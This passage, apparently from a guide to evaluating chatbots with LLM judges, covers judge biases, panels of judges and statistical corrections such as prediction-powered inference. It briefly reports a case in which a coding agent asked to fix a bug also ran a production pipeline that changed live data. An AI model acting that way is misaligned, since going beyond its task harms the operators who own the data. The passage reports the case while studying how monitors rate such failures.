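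Most of the judges chose markdown more often than people did, which suggests that they weren't preferring it only because it is easier to read. Four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, whereas two people who judged 30 of the style pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large for most of the judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict helped but didn't solve the problem, reducing the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

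Changing only the length of a text is surprisingly hard. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad and elaborate scientific claims, in 67% of the first 46 cases most annotators thought the meaning had changed. The model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Filtering out such phrases reduced the figure to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often that the researchers dropped both kinds of edit.

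The help-desk judge doesn't compare pairs, but the length and style tests still apply to it. The company could make two copies of 50 conversations, with polite filler added to the assistant's replies in one and paragraphs turned into lists in the other. A second person should confirm that the content is unchanged. For each copy, the company should then count verdicts that change from fail to pass separately from those that change from pass to fail. If 8 verdicts change in each direction, the judge is inconsistent, but if 15 change to pass and 1 changes to fail, it favours the added filler or lists. All five models in the table are old, so the company can't assume that a current judge has the same biases.

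### Favouring its own model family

The judge may come from the same model family as one of the assistants. Awuni and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 to test how much this matters. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

The obvious test is to compare how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 62% and the other families' answers 46% on average, which looks like strong favouritism, while the Yi judge showed no gap at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so this test mostly measured the quality of the answers. (Its results had a correlation of 0.95 with quality.) A fairer test keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

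| Answers from | Win rate from own family's judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi have the same bias, which the obvious test exaggerated for one and hid for the other.

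This comparison alone can't show which judge is right, because Yi's judge might recognise real merits that the others miss. To check, the researchers added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their analysis, and the estimated bias did not shrink. They also found that each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer was about twice as predictable to a judge from the same family. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%, so judges may partly favour text that resembles their own. However, this is a correlation, and something else could be the cause.

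*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that in medical evaluations every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it, rather than because it favours its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own poor answer with how often it chooses a similarly poor one from a model of about the same ability. It counts only the excess as self-preference.

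The simplest precaution for the help desk is to use a judge from a model family that neither assistant belongs to. If that isn't possible, the company can grade the same conversations with judges from two families and see whether the gap between the assistants' scores changes.

### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge could pass every test so far by never changing its verdict. The company also needs edits that should change it, such as these edits to a conversation that passes "states the policy correctly":

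| Edit | Correct verdict afterwards |
|---|---|
| Change "refunds take 14 days" to "refunds take 40 days" | Fail |
| Delete the warning that sale items can't be returned, when the customer asked about one | Fail |
| Turn a paragraph into a list | Pass |
| Replace "we regret the delay" with "sorry about the delay" | Pass |

Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would catch all the real changes too.

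Chen and colleagues ran a careful test of this kind, in which judges kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits but also after most of the meaningful ones. It covered seven judges and four domains. One model family wrote the edits, another checked them, and the judges came from neither. Three people then labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect. Of the 288 edits meant to make a claim go further beyond its evidence, 246 passed. Without the human check, judges would have lost marks for ignoring any of the 42 that failed.

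A judge whose verdicts change easily will catch more meaningful edits, so the researchers also had to make the judges comparable. They had each judge give a score, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that the judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. With these cut-offs, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed on 56% of the meaningful edits and Llama 4 Scout's on 9%. A looser requirement would have raised these figures, and because the judges were mostly small, cheap models, the results are weak evidence about the best judges now available.

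Judges responded to 38% of edits that widened a claim to cover more situations, but to only 26% of those that made a claim more confident. They responded least often, 21% of the time, to edits that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven judges did better on widened claims than on more confident ones, which suggests a shared weakness that comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed.

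With edits, the help desk doesn't have to wait for rare failures to occur. Reviewers can write 50 misstatements of policy in an afternoon. If the judge misses 10 of them, its true miss rate on such edits is probably between 11% and 33%. The missed edits show which kinds of mistake the judge fails to catch, but the range isn't an estimate of its miss rate on real misstatements, which may be subtler.

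### Estimating several biases at once

The new assistant's replies may be longer and also come from the judge's own family, so the company may not know which feature the judge is rewarding. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose estimating such effects together in a regression. For pass/fail verdicts on the help desk, it could take this form:

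log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + assistant + (grader × assistant) + conversation + (grader's length effect × length)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each term estimates a separate effect:

- **Grader:** how lenient this judge or person is overall.
- **Assistant:** how well this assistant does across all graders.
- **Grader × assistant:** whether this grader is especially lenient towards this assistant, which is where own-family bias would appear.
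- **Conversation:** whether this conversation tends to get a pass from everyone.
- **Length:** how much longer replies raise this grader's chance of giving a pass.

The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect rather than just a single estimate. It can also show whether graders disagree randomly or consistently. In one example, people consistently scored answers higher than the automated graders did, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was a constant shift that a researcher could correct.

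All of their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large the biases are in practice. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, applied a simpler regression to real verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It allowed for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, and found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family.

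The company should include its human reviewers as graders, or the regression will only compare judges with each other. It should also interpret the grader × assistant term carefully, because the term can be large even if the judge treats both assistants alike. For example, the judge from the first calibration set overstates a true pass rate of 50% far more than one of 80%, only because the worse assistant has more failures that the judge can miss. To rule this out, the company can compare the judge's error rates on the two assistants, separately for conversations that people passed and those they failed.

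### Whether several judges help

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k judges have errors of the same size, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, 32 are worth 1.94, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

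Real panels seem to be about that limited. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question. They compared the split of the models' answers with the split of the people's, and calculated that 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would have come equally close on the three sets. When they counted only whether each model gave the people's majority answer, the panel was worth about two independent votes. Doubling it to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 people.

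Choosing judges for variety can still improve accuracy. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and tried replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets (the three above and one about toxic comments), at least one replacement made the panel more varied and raised the accuracy of its majority vote, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models ranked between 1st and 6th individually, and the added ones between 15th and 32nd. The strong models had been making the same mistakes, so removing one did little harm. The gains are small and probably overstated, because the researchers chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

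Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found a similar benefit when 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. Averaging different models consistently worked better than running one model several times, because repeated runs reduce random variation but not the model's bias. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, and the best panel of each size included models from more than one family. But ranking improved only slightly, with the correlation to the reference scores rising from 0.90 for the best single judge to 0.92 for the best three. Those scores came from a pipeline of several models, which may favour panels.

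Averaging judges' scores can't remove an error when every judge scores too low. In one of Apollo Research's cases, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data. The reference severity was 8, but the reported scores from individual judges ranged from 2 to 7, so any average of them would have been too low.

A panel can also introduce bias. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google advises running at least two different models and using their consensus to spot problems. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but they may agree only because they share an error.

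The company can find out what a second judge would add by running it on the calibration set. The first judge missed 24 of the 60 conversations that human reviewers failed. If the second judge also misses 24 and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only about 10 conversations should be missed by both. If both miss the same 20, the second judge adds very little, and the company should try a judge from another model family or spend the money on human reviews.

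## Estimating averages and comparing systems from the evaluator's scores

Suppose the judge has graded all 100,000 conversations on "answers the question" and passed 80% of them. If the company treats these conversations as a random sample of its assistant's work, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.8% to 80.2%. This interval accounts for random variation in which conversations were sampled, but not for the judge's mistakes.

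Scoring more conversations narrows the confidence interval around the judge's pass rate but doesn't correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of conversations and people would have passed only 77%. With 100 conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 72% to 88%, which includes the right answer. With 1,000, it would run from 77.5% to 82.5% and just miss it. With 100,000, it would run from about 79.8% to 80.2%, well above the right answer.

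### How the judge's errors bias the pass rate

With θ for the true pass rate, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity, the judge's expected pass rate p is, as before,

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀.

The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J, and it determines how much of a real change shows up in the judge's scores. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% has a J of 0.65, so if the assistant's true pass rate rises by 10 points, the pass rate measured by the judge rises by 6.5 points.

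The bias can go in either direction. This judge's two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), or about 86%. Its estimate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. Its estimate would be 62.5% for an assistant that truly passes 50% of the time, but about 94% for one that passes 98%. Subtracting a few points because the judge seems "lenient" would therefore work only for some assistants.

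### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the same formula for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With p = 0.80, q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.70, the true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

The company has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set. Say people and the judge both grade 300 random conversations, with these (invented) results:

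| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| People: fail | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 239 | 61 | 300 |

Sensitivity is 218 of 230, or 95%, and specificity is 49 of 70, or 70%. Because these are estimates, the corrected pass rate needs an interval that allows for errors in them too. Lee and colleagues use

θ ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

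where n is the number of conversations that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failing and passing conversations in the calibration set. The three terms under the square root are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, in its specificity and in its sensitivity. Dividing by J then magnifies all three. For the help desk the interval is about 72% to 82%. (Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary verdicts to each count, which makes the interval more dependable in small samples. Here it moves the ends by about 0.2 points at most.)

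Only the first term depends on n, the number of judge scores. With 1,000 scores the margin is ±6.4 points, and with 100,000 it is ±5.1. Ten million would still leave it at ±5.1, because the other two terms depend on the 300 human labels. The company would need about 1,200 labels to halve the margin.

Lee and colleagues found that the correction removes the bias. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 judge scores and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few true pass rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they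 examined, although the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

Correcting the judge's bias doesn't guarantee a better estimate than the human labels give on their own. The 300 human labels alone give a pass rate of 76.7% with a margin of error of 4.8 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's 5.1. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't directly use the pass rate that people found in the random sample.

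Lee and colleagues worked out when their estimate beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90% helps if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, the judge never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

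### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips the error rates and estimates the bias directly. The true average equals the judge's average minus the judge's average error, and the calibration set shows what that error is:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled conversations − average of (judge's score − human score) on the calibration set.

In the calibration set of 300 conversations, the judge wrongly passed 21 and wrongly failed 12. Its average error is (21 − 12) / 300, or 0.03, so the corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the company picks the calibration set at random and the human labels are right.

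Its variance (the square of the standard error) is the sum of two terms: p(1 − p)/n for the judge's average, and the variance of the errors divided by the size of the calibration set. The judge was wrong on 11% of the 300 conversations, so the second term is (0.11 − 0.03²) / 300, and the margin is 3.7 points. This margin also stops shrinking when the company adds only judge scores.

PPI is easy to extend beyond pass/fail labels. If reviewers can answer "either is defensible" and the company counts that as half a pass, a judge that passes such a conversation has an error of 0.5, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a full table of how often each human label receives each judge label, so three labels require six error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades and a judge that avoided extreme ones. The judge gave "weak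 accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to about 265. But a rare grade needs enough human-labelled examples, or the estimates of its error rates will be mostly noise.

### Which correction is more precise

Both corrections turn out to be versions of one formula:

estimate = people's average on the calibration set + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the calibration set).

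Here the judge's scores indicate whether the calibration set happened to be easier or harder than the other conversations. At the help desk, the judge passed 79.7% of the calibration set and 80.0% of the rest, so the calibration set was probably a little harder than average. The weight λ determines how much to adjust the estimate for this difference. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that a weight of 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

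A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance. For pass/fail labels and a large set of judge scores, λ is almost exactly the share of judge-passed conversations that people also passed, minus the share of judge-failed conversations that people passed. Here those shares are 91% and 20%, so λ is about 0.71.

The table compares the methods for this judge and for the earlier one that agreed with people on 92% of conversations but caught only 10 of 50 failures. It assumes 300 human labels and a very large number of judge scores in each case.

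| Method | λ, this judge | Margin in points | λ, weak judge | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| PPI | 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 15.4 |

With the weak judge, Rogan–Gladen multiplies every chance difference between the two sets of conversations by 6.3, which makes its estimate useless. Plain PPI is also worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ gives the weak judge little weight, so its estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

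Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that part of this pattern holds in general. For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and no standard estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ on pass/fail labels. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

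They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated only 10% of the votes as known. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the human votes alone. Each split contained only 41 to 49 of them, which by the usual formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. Even the best correction therefore gained nothing from these judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. PPI++ should do no worse than human labels alone in large samples, but here it had to estimate how much weight to give the judge from very few labels.

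For a single pass rate, the company should use PPI++. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it depends only on the judge's error rates, so it stays unbiased if the pass rate changes after calibration, as long as the error rates don't. For the same reason, it is tempting to calibrate a judge on one assistant and reuse the estimated error rates for another.

### Comparing two assistants

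Suppose the old and new assistants both answer the question 77% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 95% for both, but its specificity is 70% for the old assistant and only 50% for the new one, perhaps because the new one's bad answers sound more confident. The judge will pass about 80% of the old assistant's conversations and 85% of the new one's. With 10,000 conversations from each, the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.5 to 5.7 points, so the new assistant appears clearly better even though both answer the question equally often.

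The company could calibrate the judge on the old assistant, for which it already has labels, and use the same error rates to correct both scores. That makes the comparison worse:

| | Old assistant | New assistant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80.1% | 84.7% | 4.6 |
| Both corrected with the old assistant's error rates | 77.0% | 84.1% | 7.1 |
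| Each corrected with its own error rates | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a formula for this error. If the company corrects the new assistant's score with the old one's error rates, the bias is

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J,

where θ is the new assistant's true pass rate and J is the judge's value for the old assistant. Here it is [0 + 0.23 × 0.20] / 0.65, or 7.1 points.

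When both assistants share a calibration, the specificity term cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction can therefore make a gap larger, but it can't change which assistant is ahead. A shared PPI correction doesn't help either, because it subtracts the same three points from both scores and leaves the false gap at 4.6.

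The paper tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key gave the true scores. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The results with Mistral Large as the judge, as Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

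| Method | Maths (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma had a small lead, but the shared calibration estimated that it was 33 points behind, and the true difference fell well outside the interval. The calibration labels came from Qwen's answers, and the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half from each model, and correctly put Gemma ahead. It still overstated the lead by about ten points, which may be partly due to chance, because the paper used only one random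 split of the questions.

The paper recommends calculating J separately for each system, with an interval around the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the systems should not share a calibration. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. In maths, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero, yet the shared calibration produced a false lead for Qwen. The check also requires labels for both systems' outputs, which reduces the amount of labelling saved by sharing.

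Comparing systems by a judge's raw scores can give the right answer by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large as judge gave Gemma a raw score of 72% and Qwen 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. Both raw scores were 39 points too high, so the difference between them was almost exactly right. When Gemma 4 31B was the judge, the errors didn't cancel, and the raw scores put Qwen four points ahead. A correct ranking in one test is poor evidence that the judge's errors will cancel in the next.

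The help-desk company should label conversations from both assistants. If it splits 300 labels evenly between them and applies PPI to each half, the margin on the difference in the example is about eight points. The raw scores' margin is only one point, but it understates the uncertainty. The company can narrow the eight-point margin by giving both assistants the same customer questions and labelling both replies to each one. Some questions are hard for any assistant, and pairing the replies removes that variation from the comparison.

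The same problem arises with the company's 200 products. If the company corrects every product's pass rate with one set of error rates, it assumes that the judge is as accurate on kettles as on phones. With only one or two labelled conversations per product, it can't check this assumption. It could instead group the products into a few large categories and calibrate the judge within each.

### Why high agreement doesn't prevent false findings

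Researchers often show that a judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. These tests should find a difference between two equally good systems only 5% of the time. In simulations, Arawjo found that this false positive rate was much higher when the judge's scores were biased towards one system. For scores on a five-point scale, the rate was highest when common agreement measures such as weighted kappa were around 0.80 to 0.90, in the "almost perfect" range, and it returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the correlation with human scores rose.

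This is probably because random noise and bias affect a test differently. Noise lowers a judge's agreement with people, but it also makes differences between systems harder to detect, including false ones caused by bias. A judge with less noise therefore agrees better with people, but any bias that remains is more likely to be detected as a difference between systems.

Suppose people's scores for two equally good assistants vary with a standard deviation of one point, and a judge gives the new assistant an undeserved 0.2 points. The company grades 500 conversations from each. The only thing that changes in this table is how much random noise the judge adds:

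| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with people | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.45 | 29% |
| 1 point | 0.71 | 61% |
| 0.5 points | 0.89 | 81% |
| None | 0.995 | 89% |

The bias alone lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.995, so an evaluator can have this bias and still reach almost any agreement figure that a researcher would consider good. This is also why the risk in the simulations fell only when agreement was nearly perfect, which is possible only when there is hardly any bias.

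For pass/fail verdicts, higher kappas did mean fewer false findings, probably because a judge's bias can't be larger than its error rate, and a high kappa requires a low error rate. But at a kappa of 0.81, raw scores still produced false findings about 37% of the time. With a PPI correction, the false-finding rate averaged 4.7% across all of these simulations.

Arawjo also uses an invented study, with real essays and judge scores, to show how this could happen to a careful researcher. The researcher wants to know whether the quality of 860 student essays differs between four topics. Six judges from six providers score every essay from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people then score 30 randomly chosen essays from each topic without knowing which topic each essay came from. Weighted kappa between the people and the judges is 0.66, or "substantial agreement".

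Trained raters scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). But a standard test on the LLM judges' scores gave a significant difference (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. These errors are small on a five-point scale, but with hundreds of essays they were enough to produce a false finding. After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

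Arawjo then repeated the analysis 300 times, each time with a different random choice of which essays people labelled. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judges would usually have looked trustworthy. The raw finding was the same every time because the judges' scores hadn't changed, but the corrected test found a difference in only 5% of the repetitions. The case shows that random sampling, blinded raters and a panel of judges are not enough to prevent a false finding. It doesn't show how often published findings are wrong, because Arawjo chose these topics for their very close true averages and the judges were mostly small, cheap models.

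Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example by Arawjo, new style rules make the written feedback from an AI tool for practising job interviews better but shorter, and the judge is biased towards longer feedback. The true gain is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's raw scores change by −0.08, even though its agreement with people is 0.83. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version gives an estimate of +1.43, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

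It is not enough to subtract the estimated bias from every score and then run an ordinary test. The test would treat 100,000 adjusted scores as if people had given them, and ignore the uncertainty in a correction based on 300 labels. The company needs a test whose standard error includes that uncertainty, and it needs one however high the agreement is. (Arawjo's advice that a judge's scores should predict at least 40% of the variation in human labels is about how much labelling the judge saves, not about when to skip the correction.)

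PPI can understate uncertainty when the judge agrees with people on every conversation in a small labelled sample. If the judge matches them on all 30, for example, PPI estimates its error as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and the corrected interval is as narrow as the raw one. Yet a judge that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of matching people on all 30. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary conversations to the labelled set for each system, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. These keep the estimated bias at zero but stop the calculation from treating the judge as perfect.

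## How many human reviews are needed, and of which items

Projects often choose the number of human reviews by convenience and then report only the judge's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes planning the reviews as carefully as researchers plan a clinical trial, and keeping them in the final estimate. The design has two stages:

1. The judge grades every conversation.
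2. People grade a sample, for which the company has set each conversation's chance of selection.

If every conversation has the same chance of being selected for human review, the estimate is essentially the one from prediction-powered inference. If the chances differ, each error that reviewers find in the judge's grades is weighted by the inverse of that conversation's chance of selection. An error in a conversation with a 1 in 20 chance counts 20 times, because that conversation also represents 19 others that nobody reviewed.

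### The sample-size formula

The company first works out n*, the number of reviews it would need without a judge. For a pass rate of about 77% and a margin of five points, n* is 272. It also needs N, the number of conversations the judge grades, and ρ², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores predict. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human reviews, n, gives

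n = n* × N(1 − ρ²) / (N − n*ρ²).

In the paper's main example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 items, people have to review 200 × 2,000 × 0.3 / (2,000 − 140), or about 65. Other values of N give (rounded up):

| Items the judge grades | Human reviews |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 800 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 61 |

At least n*(1 − ρ²) human reviews are always needed, which is 60 here, because extra judge grades don't make the correction more precise. Extra grades save even fewer reviews when the judge is weak. For example, when n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judge's grades from 200 to 400 saves only three reviews.

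*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) found in simulations that the benefit of adding machine grades levels off at about 10 to 20 machine-graded items per human label. If the help-desk company can afford 400 human reviews, it would get nearly all the benefit for its overall pass rates by having the judge grade 8,000 conversations. Grading the other 92,000 is useful for other purposes, such as looking for dangerous advice.

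The floor also gives a simple rule, which is that a judge reduces the number of reviews by a share of about ρ². For pass/fail labels, the company can calculate ρ² from the judge's error rates:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)],

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, θ is the true pass rate and p is the judge's pass rate. For "answers the question", J is 0.65, θ is 0.77 and p is 0.80, so ρ² is about 0.47. The judge therefore cuts the 272 reviews to about 145. If the judge and people pass the same share of conversations, ρ² is simply kappa squared.

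A judge saves few human reviews when the outcome is rare. Chen and colleagues planned a study of skin images in which 1.8% showed melanoma. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in that rate would take 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without a model and about 1,300 with any of the three models they tried, because ρ² stayed below 0.05. The help desk has the same problem with dangerous advice. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains it, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Even this judge's ρ² would be only about 0.07, because more than nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

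### Which conversations people should read

If the judge is good at some kinds of conversation and poor at others, the company can send more reviews to the second kind. In another of Kim's examples, the judge grades 1,000 items in two equal groups. Its ρ² is 0.8 in one group, say refunds, and 0.3 in the other, say warranties. All three of these designs are at least as precise as 200 reviews without a judge (the even split is calculated from the paper's formula):

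| Design | Refund reviews | Warranty reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Even split | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| Poor | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The poor design uses most of its human reviews on items the judge already evaluates reliably, so it loses nearly all the benefit of having a judge.

The design that needs the fewest human reviews for a given precision assigns them in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the spread in human labels that the judge fails to predict. If human labels vary equally in both groups, that spread is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. It is √0.7 for warranties and √0.2 for refunds, so warranties get nearly twice as many reviews if the groups are the same size.

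The most efficient design needs only 8% fewer reviews than an even split. The largest reduction in Kim's scenarios was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%. The company would also have to know ρ² for each group in advance, which it usually doesn't.

Researchers can use the judge's own confidence to guess where its errors are. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided items into ten groups by automatic score and collected more human ratings in groups where the scorer seemed less certain. On one set of summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the scorer gave about as precise an estimate as 600 would have given alone. The gain comes from grouping, uneven allocation and a statistical correction together, so the result doesn't show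 how much each one contributes.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the effects of grouping items by score and of linear correction separately. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those each method selected. Without grouping, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher in their eight tests on preference data. Once the items were in ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

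Allocating labels unevenly, based on the scorer's confidence, reduced the squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. For that system, the scorer was almost certain that every answer in the top group was right, so the group got only 5 of the 250 labels instead of 25. People had accepted only 77% of those answers, so the group needed more than 5 labels.

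Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a simpler design. The company groups conversations by the judge's score, reviews the same share of each group, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its size. A pass/fail judge produces two groups, so if it passes 80% of conversations, 80% of the reviews go to those and 20% to the ones it failed. For a large dataset this is about as precise as PPI++, and the company doesn't have to estimate a weight for the judge. Using more groups can increase the error. With 100 labels, splitting one dataset into 40 groups left 30 of them with only two labels each, and a coarser split gave a smaller error.

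Groups of conversations can share one calculation of how many reviews are needed, but each criterion needs its own. Refund and warranty conversations both contribute to one pass rate, so a precise result for one can make up for a rough result for the other. "States the policy correctly" and "shows understanding of the customer" have separate pass rates, and grades on one don't measure the other. Kim suggests treating the 21 questions about empathy from Kumar and colleagues' study as groups, but that makes sense only if somebody wants a single average over all 21. A reviewer who has spent five minutes reading a conversation can grade it on all three criteria, so the company needs only as many reviews as its most demanding criterion requires, not the sum of all three.

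### When the judge is no better than the assistant

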